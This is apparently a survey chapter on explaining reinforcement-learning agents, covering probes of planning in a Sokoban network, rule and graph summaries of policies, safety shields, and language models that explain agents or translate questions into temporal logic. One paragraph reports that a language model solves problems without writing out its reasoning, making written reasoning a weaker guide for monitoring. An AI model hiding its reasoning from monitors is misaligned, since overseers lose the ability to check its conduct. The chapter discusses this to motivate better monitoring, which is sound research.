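Behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent plans ahead or reacts to each situation with a learned habit. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. Planning ahead helps because a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in planning program or built-in model of the game.

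The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers based on weighted sums of these numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later in the game and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. The correct answers came from how each game continued.

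The probes did much better than similar probes that saw only the board. They had only 160 adjustable numbers each, so they could hardly have solved the puzzles themselves, and the information must have been in the network. Their predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some had gaps.

The routes also changed as the network calculated. In some examples, it replaced a direct route that could not work with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate during the wait. This suggests the network was improving its plan, since the board had not changed.

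A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the agent's plan changes its route. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They shifted the network's activations toward what the probe associates with "never" on the squares of the short route, and toward what it associates with the appropriate move at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size with random probes.

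| Change | Layer | Success with trained probes | Success with random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between probes, so some of the effect may come from simply disturbing the network. But the trained probes did much better in every layer. This is strong evidence that the network represents its future route and uses this representation to choose its actions.

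The experiment is weaker evidence about the agent's goal. The changes sent the agent or a box along a longer route, but the boxes still ended up on the targets, so the experiment changed how the agent reached its goal without changing the goal. To find a goal that the agent represents, researchers would need a probe for the destination itself and levels where the possible goals lead to different places, like the CoinRun levels with the coin moved.

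The method also requires researchers to guess which concepts a network might use. This was easier in Sokoban because the network's layers have the same grid layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network that plays Sokoban. They leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in any environment.

Agents based on language models often write out their reasoning, but the written reasoning may become a less complete guide to what they are doing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team therefore considers it more urgent to improve methods for monitoring a model's internal activity directly.

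## How short can an answer be and still be true?

The full answer to when an agent takes a certain action is a list of every state in which it does so. For the blood bank's ordering policy, whose induced chain has 5,209 states, that list could include hundreds of states, and nobody would read it. Showing a few clips or reporting only the decisive reward components keeps an explanation short. A general sentence such as "It takes the shortcut whenever the passage is clear" is also short, but it makes a claim about every state, so it can be wrong about states that nobody has checked.

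### From a list of states to one sentence

Hayes and Shah (2017) described the basic method in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, a paper for the ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction. The user asks a question in one of three fixed forms, and the program answers it from recorded runs.

Suppose the delivery robot also makes trips without cargo, people sometimes block the passage, and its battery can run low. Three predicates describe its situation at S: it is carrying cargo (c), the passage is clear (p), and the battery is low (b). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the code 110 means the robot has cargo, a clear passage and a charged battery. The robot takes the shortcut in states 110, 111 and 011, and the corridor in the other five.

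| Question | What the program compares | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When do you take the shortcut? | The states in which the robot took it with all the others | When p and (c or b) |
| Why didn't you take the shortcut? (asked in state 100) | The present state with those in which the robot took it | The passage is not clear |
| What do you do when the passage is blocked? | The actions in all states without p | Take the corridor |

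The program answers the first question in four steps:

1. It sorts the recorded states into two lists, one with the states in which the robot took the shortcut and one with the rest.
2. It looks for pairs in the first list that differ in only one fact. The states 110 and 111 differ only in the battery, so the battery makes no difference there, and the pair becomes "c and p". In the same way, 111 and 011 become "p and b".
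3. It keeps the fewest conditions that together cover the first list. Here it needs both, which gives "(c and p) or (p and b)", or more briefly "p and (c or b)".
4. It replaces each letter with a phrase and puts the phrases into a sentence template.

The second and third steps are Boolean minimisation, for which Hayes and Shah used the Quine-McCluskey algorithm. The formula is correct in all eight states, but the last step, putting it into English, can introduce ambiguity. Without the formula's brackets, "When the passage is clear and it is carrying cargo or its battery is low" could also mean that a low battery is enough on its own, even if the passage is blocked.

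### The state nobody visited

Now suppose that the robot was never in state 010 (clear passage, no cargo, charged battery) during the recorded runs, so the state is in neither list. If the program may add it to either list, it will pick the one that makes the formula shorter. Adding 010 to the first list lets the program merge all four states with a clear passage, and the answer shrinks to "whenever the passage is clear". This answer agrees with every recorded run, but it is false, because the robot would take the corridor in 010.

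Always filling in "no" would not be safe either, because if the robot did take the shortcut in 010, the longer answer would be the misleading one. As with the narrow parcel and the cart, someone has to test the robot in the missing situation. One test may not be enough, because 010 stands for many detailed situations with different battery levels.

In larger tasks, almost all states are like 010. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) extended the method to teams. Its example is a rescue task similar to the one above, with a drone and two ground robots. Each of the three robots has six predicates, which gives 18 facts and 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible combinations. Only 63 of these occurred in the sampled runs.

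A direct adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method answered the question "When does the drone rescue the victim?" with two conditions. One is that the drone detects the victim and the first ground robot does not detect the fire. This condition fixes two facts and leaves 16 open, so it fits 65,536 combinations, at least 65,473 of which never occurred. Many of those that never occurred are probably impossible, and being wrong about them does no harm, but for the others the answer is a guess.

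### Leaving out facts

The drone's answer also mentions the fire, which is irrelevant to a rescue, and omits that a rescue takes two robots. Boggess and colleagues therefore added a filter. For each task, the designers specify which robots have to cooperate and which facts are relevant. For a rescue, the program keeps only the 6 facts about the victim, out of 18. A typical answer is then that robot III rescues the victim when it and either robot I or robot II detect the victim.

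The filter also saves time, because minimisation gets much slower as the number of facts grows. The table shows how many clauses the answers to "when" questions contain and how long the answers take to compute.

| Task | Robots | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 4 clauses, 72 ms | 4 clauses, 1 ms |
| Search and rescue | 5 | No answer within an hour | 10 clauses, 74 ms |
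| Warehouse | 4 | 12 clauses, 3.3 s | 5 clauses, 83 ms |
| Warehouse | 19 | No answer within an hour | 7 clauses, 3.9 s |
| Collecting food | 4 | 10 clauses, 3.6 s | 2 clauses, 1 ms |

In a study with 116 people, participants answered 5.2 of 6 questions about the robots correctly with the shorter, filtered explanations and 2.3 of 6 with the unfiltered ones. They also rated the filtered explanations higher on all seven scales, including completeness and trust. The shorter answers were more informative here partly because the designers had contributed their knowledge of which tasks need two robots.

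That knowledge is about the task, though, and the policy may depend on other things. If the drone had learned to rescue the victim only after another robot had put out the fire, the filter would remove the fire from the answer, and the user would get a wrong account of when the drone acts. A developer could test whether any of the removed facts change the agent's action.

Boggess and colleagues also summarise a whole policy by its most probable successful run, shown as a chart of which robots complete which task in what order. On average, people answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 of 2 with an animation of the run. For the original delivery robot, the most probable run is "shortcut, passage, dock", with a probability of 0.8. A chart of this run would leave out the jams, so it should at least show that probability.

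### Merging similar states

An answer can also be a small graph. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) describes CAPS, the program that xSRL builds on. CAPS records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and uses a decision tree to divide the states into groups. Each group becomes a node labelled in English, and arrows between the nodes show the agent's actions and their probabilities.

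Cutting the tree higher up gives fewer and larger groups. CAPS chooses the height with the lowest total cost:

cost = error in the states' values + average entropy of the actions within a group + λ × number of groups

The entropy is 0 if the agent takes the same action throughout a group. The constant λ sets the penalty for each additional node, so whoever chooses λ decides how much extra accuracy justifies a larger graph. In Liu and colleagues' tests, both the value error and the entropy rose as the graphs got smaller.

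CAPS labels a group of states with the predicates that hold in more than a set share of them. Liu and colleagues found that Hayes and Shah's method often produced no label, because a single unusual state can rule out a predicate. For one group in a pole-balancing task, that method gave no explanation, while CAPS described the pole as standing up and the cart as moving left or right, on the left or in the middle. The CAPS label is more helpful, although "moving left or right" means only that the cart is moving. The threshold also allows a label to be false for some of the states in its group.

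Liu and colleagues tested the graphs with 163 online workers on Mountain Car, a task where a car must swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to get out. Each person saw a picture of the car and had to find the matching node and predict the next action. People who chose the wrong node learned the right one before they predicted the action.

| Explanation | Right node | Right action | Both right |
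|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | – |
| Graph by Topin and Veloso | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Graph by Zahavy and colleagues | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports accurate interpretation 80% of the time with CAPS, against 10% for the next best baseline. In the detailed results, 70% of people got both answers right with CAPS and 16% with the baseline, still a large difference. But only the CAPS graph had text labels, so the study mainly shows that labels help people find their place in a graph. It used only three pictures from one task and does not show that CAPS merges states better than the other methods.

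In a second study, students could ask CAPS what-if questions about two agents. Their confidence that they understood the agent rose in 29% of cases and fell in 20% for a simple grid world. For Mountain Car, it rose in 48% and fell in 18%. These results are also less favourable than the figure in the abstract, where 68.2% of users became more confident.

### How closely does a short answer match the policy?

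Liu and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of the agent's actions that match the graph's predictions. They ran the agents for about 2,000 steps in each of five tasks, and CAPS matched or beat the other two graphs in four.

An answer can match a high share of the policy's actions and still contain important errors. Suppose the delivery robot has left S 1,000 times. It was in state 110 for 700 of those departures, in 111 for 150 and in 011 for 30. The passage was blocked the other 120 times, and state 010 never occurred.

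| Answer to "When does it take the shortcut?" | Facts used | Agreement with the records | Right about 010? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 88% | No |
| When the passage is clear | 1 | 100% | No |
| When the passage is clear and it has cargo | 2 | 97% | Yes |
| When the passage is clear and it has cargo or a low battery | 3 | 100% | Yes |

"Always" agrees with 88% of the robot's decisions, although it is wrong every time the passage is blocked. Agreement also cannot distinguish between the two answers that score 100%, because the records don't include the only state on which they differ. The answer that scores 97% matches the recorded runs less closely but is right about 010.

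A decision tree that imitates the policy has the same weakness. The full tree for the robot would test the passage, then the cargo, then the battery. Without the last two tests, its answer becomes "when the passage is clear", and without any tests, "always". VIPER, a method by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), trains such trees by giving more weight to states where a wrong action would lose the most reward. This helps with rare but important decisions, as long as those states occur in the training data.

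*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for the shortest set of logical rules that fits examples of what an agent did and did not do in certain situations. In a warehouse task, the program learned that a robot turns right when it is carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point lies to the east.

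Veronese and colleagues measure agreement by the activation rate, which is how often, for each action, the rules produce that action when the agent takes it. The measure ignores cases where the rules produce an action the agent didn't take, so the rule "always" would score 100% for the delivery robot's shortcut. Even by this lenient measure, the warehouse rules, though easy to read individually, reached only about 30% at the end of training. They did better for loading a shelf than for moving around, and worse in larger warehouses.

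Veronese and colleagues tested which facts matter most by randomly changing one kind of fact at a time. Agreement fell most when they changed the robot's own load or the positions of requested shelves, and least when they changed the other robot's position. Designers who want shorter rules could therefore leave out the other robot's position first, though the researchers did not test how agreement changes with the length of the rules.

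### What a shorter answer costs

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurements. Its program converts each number in a state into a level, such as low, medium or high. It then groups similar states and describes each group by the levels its most common states share. Each description is one condition, and the program joins the conditions with "or".

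Terra and colleagues turned these texts back into rules. If several actions fit a state, the rules output the one with the strongest support in the recordings. If none fits, they use the nearest condition. The researchers could then compare the rules' outputs with the agent's actions and run the rules in place of the agent. They did this for three standard tasks (balancing a pole, Mountain Car and landing a spacecraft) and for a simulated phone network in which agents tilt the antennas.

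The number of levels affects length and accuracy. The F1 score in the table weights each action equally, so it is low if the rules get a rare action wrong.

| Levels | Conditions | Accuracy | F1 score | States without a matching condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.8 | 74.7% | 59.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 15.7 | 78.5% | 70.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 17.6 | 76.8% | 69.9% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 20.3 | 80.2% | 75.1% | 5.0% |
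| 6 | 21.3 | 79.8% | 75.1% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 20.6 | 79.4% | 74.3% | 6.7% |

Shortening the explanations from about 20 conditions to 15 lowered accuracy by 5.5 points and F1 by 16 points, so the explanations lost the most accuracy on rare actions. In Mountain Car, the two-level rules matched 88% of the agent's actions, but their F1 was only 61%. With five levels, the explanations were twice as long and F1 rose to 87%, and adding more levels brought no further improvement.

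But longer answers are not always more accurate. With only high and low as levels, Hayes and Shah's method needed an average of 57 conditions to explain the spacecraft, compared with 24 for the new program, and both matched the agent only about 42% of the time. In the pole and Mountain Car tasks, Hayes and Shah's method gave no explanation. When every combination of levels has occurred with an action, the minimised formula is "always", which leaves no condition to report.

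Terra and colleagues avoid this by ignoring rare states. Their F1 score was highest, at 54%, when they kept only the most common states in each group, up to 70% of the recorded cases. It fell to 43% when they included every state. They conclude that the rare states are mostly outliers. Leaving them out is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the agent usually does, but someone asking about failures may be asking about those rare states.

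Letting the rules choose the actions revealed errors that were not apparent from the accuracy figures. In the pole task, two-level rules matched about 73% of the agent's actions but earned an average of only 17% of the highest score, because a few mistakes at critical moments are enough to make the pole fall. The Mountain Car rules reached the goal in some runs.

The phone network gave the opposite result. Rules that matched 70% of the agent's actions earned 0.544 points per step, close to the agent's 0.554, while rules that matched 80% earned only 0.505. Rules can thus do a job well without describing how the agent does it. Reward is a good basis for choosing rules to replace the agent, but rules meant to explain it should be judged by how often they match its actions.

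### Exact answers in layers

A short answer does not have to be inaccurate if the user can ask for the rest. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to shields, the programs that block an agent's risky actions. A shield is often a huge table of the actions it allows in each state. Rieder and colleagues convert it into decision trees that match the table in every state, and present them in three layers:

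1. The first tree shows whether the current state is safe, critical (some actions are too risky), dangerous (all actions are too risky) or already unsafe.
2. For a critical or dangerous state, a second tree shows which actions the shield allows and why.
3. If the user asks why the shield blocks an action, the program shows what could happen afterwards, even if the agent then acted as safely as possible.

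With a risk limit of 5%, the original delivery robot's start would be critical, because only the corridor is allowed. The passage would be dangerous, because the robot can only try again there. To show why the shield blocks the shortcut, the program collects the most probable bad runs until their total probability reaches the limit. Here, the run from shortcut to passage to jam is enough, because its probability alone is 10%. This run proves that the risk is above 5%, so the program can leave out the full figure of 11%.

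The largest test was a self-driving car on a three-lane highway.

| Task | Entries in the table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first layer | Nodes in the second layer (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |

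The layers help most where a single tree would be large, and make no useful difference in the two fixed-speed tasks. Much of the reduction in size comes from choosing good predicates. On a frozen lake, for example, the trees use the distance to the nearest hole, which indicates the danger better than the agent's coordinates do. The delivery robot's formula would also be shorter if a designer defined "in a hurry" as having cargo or a low battery. The answer "when the passage is clear and it is in a hurry" would then be exact, but only users who know the definition would understand it correctly.

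These trees explain the shield, not the learned policy, so they show which actions the agent may take but not which it will take. Rieder and colleagues have not tested the trees with users. They plan to focus later explanations on the states a trained policy visits often. For a policy with a few thousand reachable states, a developer could already list the policy's action in each state and fit an exact tree to the list.

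### Keeping a short answer true

An answer about when an agent takes an action needs two figures, coverage and reliability. Coverage is the share of the agent's uses of the action that meet the condition given in the answer. Reliability is the share of situations meeting the condition in which the agent takes the action. The answer "when the passage is clear and it has cargo" covers 850 of the delivery robot's 880 shortcuts, and the robot takes the shortcut in all 850 situations that meet this condition. The answer "always" covers all 880 shortcuts, but the robot takes the shortcut in only 88% of situations.

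Terra and colleagues tested reliability and coverage as weights for choosing between conflicting rules. Accuracy was 68% with reliability and 60% with coverage. Their sample explanation for the phone network gives a single percentage after each condition, such as 19.31%, and a user would need to know whether it is reliability or coverage.

An answer should include any exception that matters, however rare. A program that drops the least common 30% of states could first check whether any of them led to a failure, and mention those separately. Stating an exception can also make a sentence clearer. "When the passage is clear, unless it has no cargo and a charged battery" means the same as the robot's full formula, but avoids the ambiguous mix of "and" and "or".

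If nobody has tested state 010, the program could answer, "When the passage is clear. This fits all 1,000 recorded departures, but none of them had a clear passage, no cargo and a charged battery." It could also offer to run the policy in that state. With 18 facts, the program could not list every missing combination, but it could list those that differ from a recorded state in only one fact, because the agent is more likely to encounter them.

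Users should also be able to ask for more detail, as they can with Rieder and colleagues' layers. For the delivery robot, the first answer could be the sentence about the clear passage, followed on request by the counts for each of the eight states and then by individual runs. But the program should show serious exceptions straight away, because a user who does not know about them has no reason to ask.

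## Can a language model give the answers?

Most of the programs described so far accept only certain questions. Hayes and Shah's program recognises three forms of question, and ASQ-IT has users choose from menus. A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, accepts questions in any wording and replies in fluent sentences.

Developers can use a language model to answer these questions in two ways. In a direct explanation, the model reads a description or log of the agent and works out the answer itself. In a tool-based explanation, the model turns the question into a query, calls a program that computes the answer, and puts the result into words.

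Suppose a customer asks, "Will the robot get my parcel to the dock?" A language model that explains directly might read the log of 20 deliveries, find no jam, and reply that the robot is reliable. With a tool, it would write the query P=? (F dock), send it to a model checker and report the resulting probability, 8/9. A direct explanation can be wrong about any fact. With the tool, the probability is correct for the query, but the language model may have written a query that doesn't match the customer's question.

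### Explaining an agent from its log

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, built a system for direct explanations. It needs only a record of what the agent did in which states:

1. It trains a decision tree to imitate the agent.
2. For the decision in question, it follows the tree from the top to the chosen action and notes each test on the way. For the delivery robot, this path might be "passage clear, carrying cargo, so take the shortcut".
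3. It puts the path into words and adds it to a prompt, with a description of the task and a few sample explanations. The language model then writes the explanation.

The researchers tested the system on a simulated rescue, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic heals victims. They wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew the true reason for each action. Some agents cleared rubble and helped victims as soon as they found them, while others explored all the rooms first. In ambiguous situations, both kinds of agent would make the same move now but a different one next. GPT-4 explained 20 such moves for each kind, and an expert checked whether it had identified the strategy:

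| What GPT-4 received | Right about agents that rescue first | Right about agents that search first |
|---|---|---|
| Path from the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| Log of states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Neither | 70% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that the searching agents were rescuers, even when it had a log of their moves. This assumption explains how it could be right about 70% of the rescuers with no information about their behaviour. A language model might similarly assume that the delivery robot avoids the passage, because a sensible robot would.

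Even with the path, GPT-4 correctly named the searching agents' specific goal in only 35% of the ambiguous situations. The path also comes from an imitation of the agent, so an explanation can match the path and still be wrong about the agent.

In a study with 29 participants, the odds of correctly predicting an agent's next move were four times as high with path-based explanations as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with log-based explanations, so log-based explanations seem to have been worse than none. Yet participants did not significantly prefer the path-based explanations, and the errors they marked were not significantly related to the actual errors.

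### Training a model to explain

Developers can also train a language model to write better explanations. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, rewarded explanations that let a reader work out the agent's decision. The explaining model receives the preceding states, actions and rewards, but not the decision, so it can't just repeat the answer. After each sentence, a second model estimates how likely a reader is to identify the decision, and the explaining model earns a reward if the sentence raised this estimate. The researchers trained the second model on the judgements of three language models, which stood in for human readers.

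For agents fighting battles in StarCraft II, GPT-4o could infer the decision from 76.4% of the explanations. The figure was 58.2% after ordinary training on sample explanations, and 45.5% with OpenAI's o3-mini, which received no extra training. Some explanations stated the decision outright, but GPT-4o was still right in 74.3% of cases when the researchers masked these statements. Human readers tested the method only on maths problems, where they found the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 64% for the best alternative.

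These figures measure how well a reader can predict the action, which is possible even if the stated reason is wrong. "The robot takes the shortcut because its battery is low" would lead every reader to predict the shortcut, even if the battery was full. Because the explaining model doesn't know the agent's decision, almost a quarter of its StarCraft explanations led GPT-4o to predict something the agent had not done.

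*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that instead targets whether people make the right decision after reading the explanation. The method applies to yes-or-no classification, not to learned policies. Its target would suit an operator who has to decide whether to take over, but it has the same weakness, since a false reason can also lead to the right decision.

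### Grading answers against a model checker

In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker tested whether language models get the facts right by grading their answers against exact results from Storm. Any explanation of a decision relies on smaller claims, such as that an action was a mistake or that a state is a dead end. The researchers turned these claims into ten kinds of question. A question can be about a state or the available actions, cover one state or a set of them, and ask for a judgement or a comparison.

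They limited each kind of question to 20 states and chose the ones that should be hardest, such as those where the chance of success is close to 50% or where only one of many actions is best. A template described the task and the state in words, and the language model replied in a fixed format that a program could grade. The table shows the average scores for the two larger models and for random answers. Only two of the seven environments contain bottlenecks.

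| Question | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is success from this state? | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Is this state a bottleneck? | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Which action is best? | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Which action is worst? | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| How do all the actions rank? | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Does this set of states contain a bottleneck? | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
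| Does this set contain a dead end? | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Which of two states is more promising? | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Which of two states is safer? | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Which of two states is the bottleneck? | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

The results also varied between environments:

| Environment | Task | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Random answers | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, goat and cabbage | Ferry all three across a river without leaving an unsafe pair alone | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
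| Water jugs | Measure out a volume in a limited number of moves | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Transporter | Collect and deliver an item | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Stock market | Reach a target value without going bankrupt | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Frozen lake | Cross slippery ice without falling in | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Dam | Meet demand and keep the water level safe | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
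| Job shop | Finish all jobs by a deadline | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Average | | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step before it answers, did best overall, but in the job shop it did only slightly better than random answers. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, did worse than random answers. When the researchers picked states at random instead of choosing hard ones, Gemma scored 0.55, about the same as random answers.

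Averaged across all models, including the random answers, scores were lowest on questions about dead ends in a set of states (0.59) and about the worst action (0.60). Qwen3.5 also did worst on dead ends, but it scored 0.88 on the worst action. Gemma 3 1B scored exactly 0.50 on dead ends in every environment. Half of the sets contained a dead end, so it probably gave the same answer every time.

Gross and Spieker describe the grading as exact, but random answers scored 0.54 on questions about probabilities, which would be nearly impossible if only exact matches counted. Close answers probably earned partial credit, so a score of 0.85 doesn't necessarily mean that 85% of the answers were right. Some scores also seem to rest on very few cases. In four environments, every score on questions about which of two states is safer was exactly 0 or 1. Such a small number of cases would explain how random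 answers could beat Gemma 4 31B by so much.

Gross and Spieker argue that passing is necessary for explaining any policy, because a language model that misjudges the environment can't correctly explain what an agent does in it. Their argument applies when the model works out the explanation itself, but a model that only puts a computed result into words could do that without recognising dead ends.

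Passing the test is not enough to show that a language model can explain an agent's policy, because the correct answers assume the best possible behaviour, which may differ from the agent's. A model could get a perfect score without any information about the policy. The same method could grade answers to questions about a particular policy, using the Markov chain that policy induces, but this test included no such questions.

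The test also covered only three open-weight models, which anyone can download, and no leading proprietary ones. Stronger models would probably do better, so the scores are more useful for deciding what to test than for judging what the best models can do.

### Explaining or remembering?

Qwen3.5 came closest to a perfect score on two famous puzzles. These puzzles may be easier because they involve no chance, but Qwen3.5 may also have seen their solutions in its training data. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such recall. They collected 47 failures by agents crossing a frozen lake and 44 by agents landing a simulated spacecraft in Lunar Lander, a standard test environment. They then had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 explain each failure.

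For the spacecraft, the researchers also wrote a disguised prompt that removed every mention of Lunar Lander and reversed the description of the states. With this prompt, GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 gave explanations that were less correct but more concise, and that scored as more helpful. DeepSeek-R1 improved on all six measures, including correctness. This suggests that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had relied partly on prior knowledge of Lunar Lander, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the recorded run.

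But the evidence is weak. Removing the name also removes useful information, such as what the agent is trying to do, which alone could lower correctness. The differences were modest, and GPT-5 graded all the explanations, including its own, though one of the researchers reviewed the grades and found them mostly reliable.

Information a language model has memorized about an environment is often helpful, but it can mislead when the environment differs from the standard version. If a developer makes the ice in the frozen lake environment less slippery, the model's explanation of a fall may still be that the agent slipped. A developer can test for this by changing a rule and checking whether the explanation changes with it.

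### Can a language model find the cause?

In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) asked language models why a simulated robot had changed its behaviour. The robot runs a memory exercise in which a simulated person repeats a sequence of items. Its controller is a behaviour tree, a program that people build from checks and actions, so a search can establish which facts caused a decision. They changed one of the person's traits, such as memory or frustration, and asked the models about the first difference in the robot's behaviour.

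The language models received descriptions of the task and the tree, a log of the run, and examples of correct explanations. One prompt asked for a single reason and the other for several.

| Model and prompt | Valid reasons | Found the changed trait | Explanations with an invented variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, one reason | 4% | 6% | 188 of 190 |
| phi4, several reasons | 22% | 20% | 161 of 195 |
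| DeepSeek-R1 32B, one reason | 59% | 45% | 8 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, several reasons | 53% | 53% | 31 of 179 |

The researchers' own program found the changed trait in all 196 cases. It changes one fact at a time in a causal model of the robot and its surroundings and checks whether the robot would have acted differently. This comparison favours the program because it gave about ten explanations per question, while a language model could give one valid reason and still miss the changed trait. The first column is a fairer measure, and there even the better language model was wrong about two times in five. Both language models are small enough to run on one computer, so larger ones may do better.

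The search assumes that nothing depends on chance, and it can miss causes if the causal model is incomplete. STACHE uses a similar search for learned policies.

### Calling a tool

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a tool-based system for an agent that controls two pumps. The pumps feed four connected tanks, and the agent has to keep the water in the two lower tanks at set levels. One language model, the coordinator, reads the user's question and chooses a tool:

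| Question | What the tool computes |
|---|---|
| Which inputs influenced this action? | Each input's contribution, using a version of SHAP |
| What does the agent expect to gain from it? | A simulated future, with the reward split into parts and over time |
| What if pump 1 ran at 2.5 volts? | A simulated future with that voltage |
| Why not act more cautiously? | A simulated future with smoother actions |
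| Why not use an on-off controller? | A simulated future with a newly written policy |

For the question about caution, the coordinator has to turn a vague word into a number, α. The tool then calculates each action as

new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

If the agent raises a pump from 2 to 4 volts and α is 0.3, the cautious version raises it to 2.6 volts, then 3.02, and so on. An α above 1 makes the behaviour more aggressive.

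For a new policy, a second language model writes the code, a third checks whether the code does what the user asked, and a fourth suggests corrections if something goes wrong. They get up to ten attempts, and the corrections greatly reduced the number of failures. A fifth model, the explainer, describes the results. For example, when a user asked about doing the opposite of what the agent had done, the simulation showed that this would help one tank at first but make the other worse.

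The researchers wrote 90 test questions. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 chose the right tool for 97.5% of them, and the smallest model they tried did so for 88.7%. GPT-4.1 also extracted details, such as the period the user asked about, correctly every time. Most of its mistakes were on questions like "Why not keep the same action?", which more than one tool could answer.

The researchers wrote their questions to fit the tools, so real questions may be harder. They also judged the final explanations only by discussing a few examples, so it is unclear how often the wording matched the computed results.

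TalkToAgent explains single decisions, so it can't determine whether the agent ever gets stuck. It also simulates the most probable future, which for the delivery robot would leave out the jams.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

For a question about getting stuck, the language model would have to write a formula for a model checker. The system introduced in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) translates English into temporal logic, and 93.7% of its formulas were well-formed, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. GPT-4o and other general models of its generation did worse. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports more favourable results. The systems it covers translated the logic of a sentence reliably but struggled to connect the sentence's words to the facts in a particular model.

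A model checker will return a result for a well-formed formula even if the formula has the wrong meaning. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) calls such errors "silent failures". In its tests, GPT-4o correctly translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements. One requirement was that a navigation system in a certain mode would eventually produce one of four outputs. GPT-4o left out "eventually", so its formula required the output immediately. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), the most common error was leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases). In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement.

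The customer's question, "Will the robot get my parcel to the dock?", can fail in the same way:

| Query | What it asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| P=? (F dock) on the induced Markov chain | How likely is this robot to reach the dock? | 8/9 |
| Pmax=? (F dock) on the MDP | How likely is the best possible policy to reach it? | 1 |

If the language model chose the second query, it might reply, "Yes, the robot is certain to deliver your parcel." The model checker would have computed the probability of 1 correctly, but for a different policy. The customer might trust this answer more than a guess because it came from an exact method. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agents, identifies mistranslation as the root cause of such false assurance.

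One remedy is to translate the formula back into plain language. *U-Define* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, recommends showing users this translation before the check begins, along with the formal predicate that each of their phrases became. The customer would then see "How likely is the best possible robot to reach the dock?" and could object. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes an automatic version in which a judge scores how well the formula's meaning matches the original request. In one example, a formula with the wrong time limits scored 68 out of 100, so the system withheld it. The system accepted others that scored 95.

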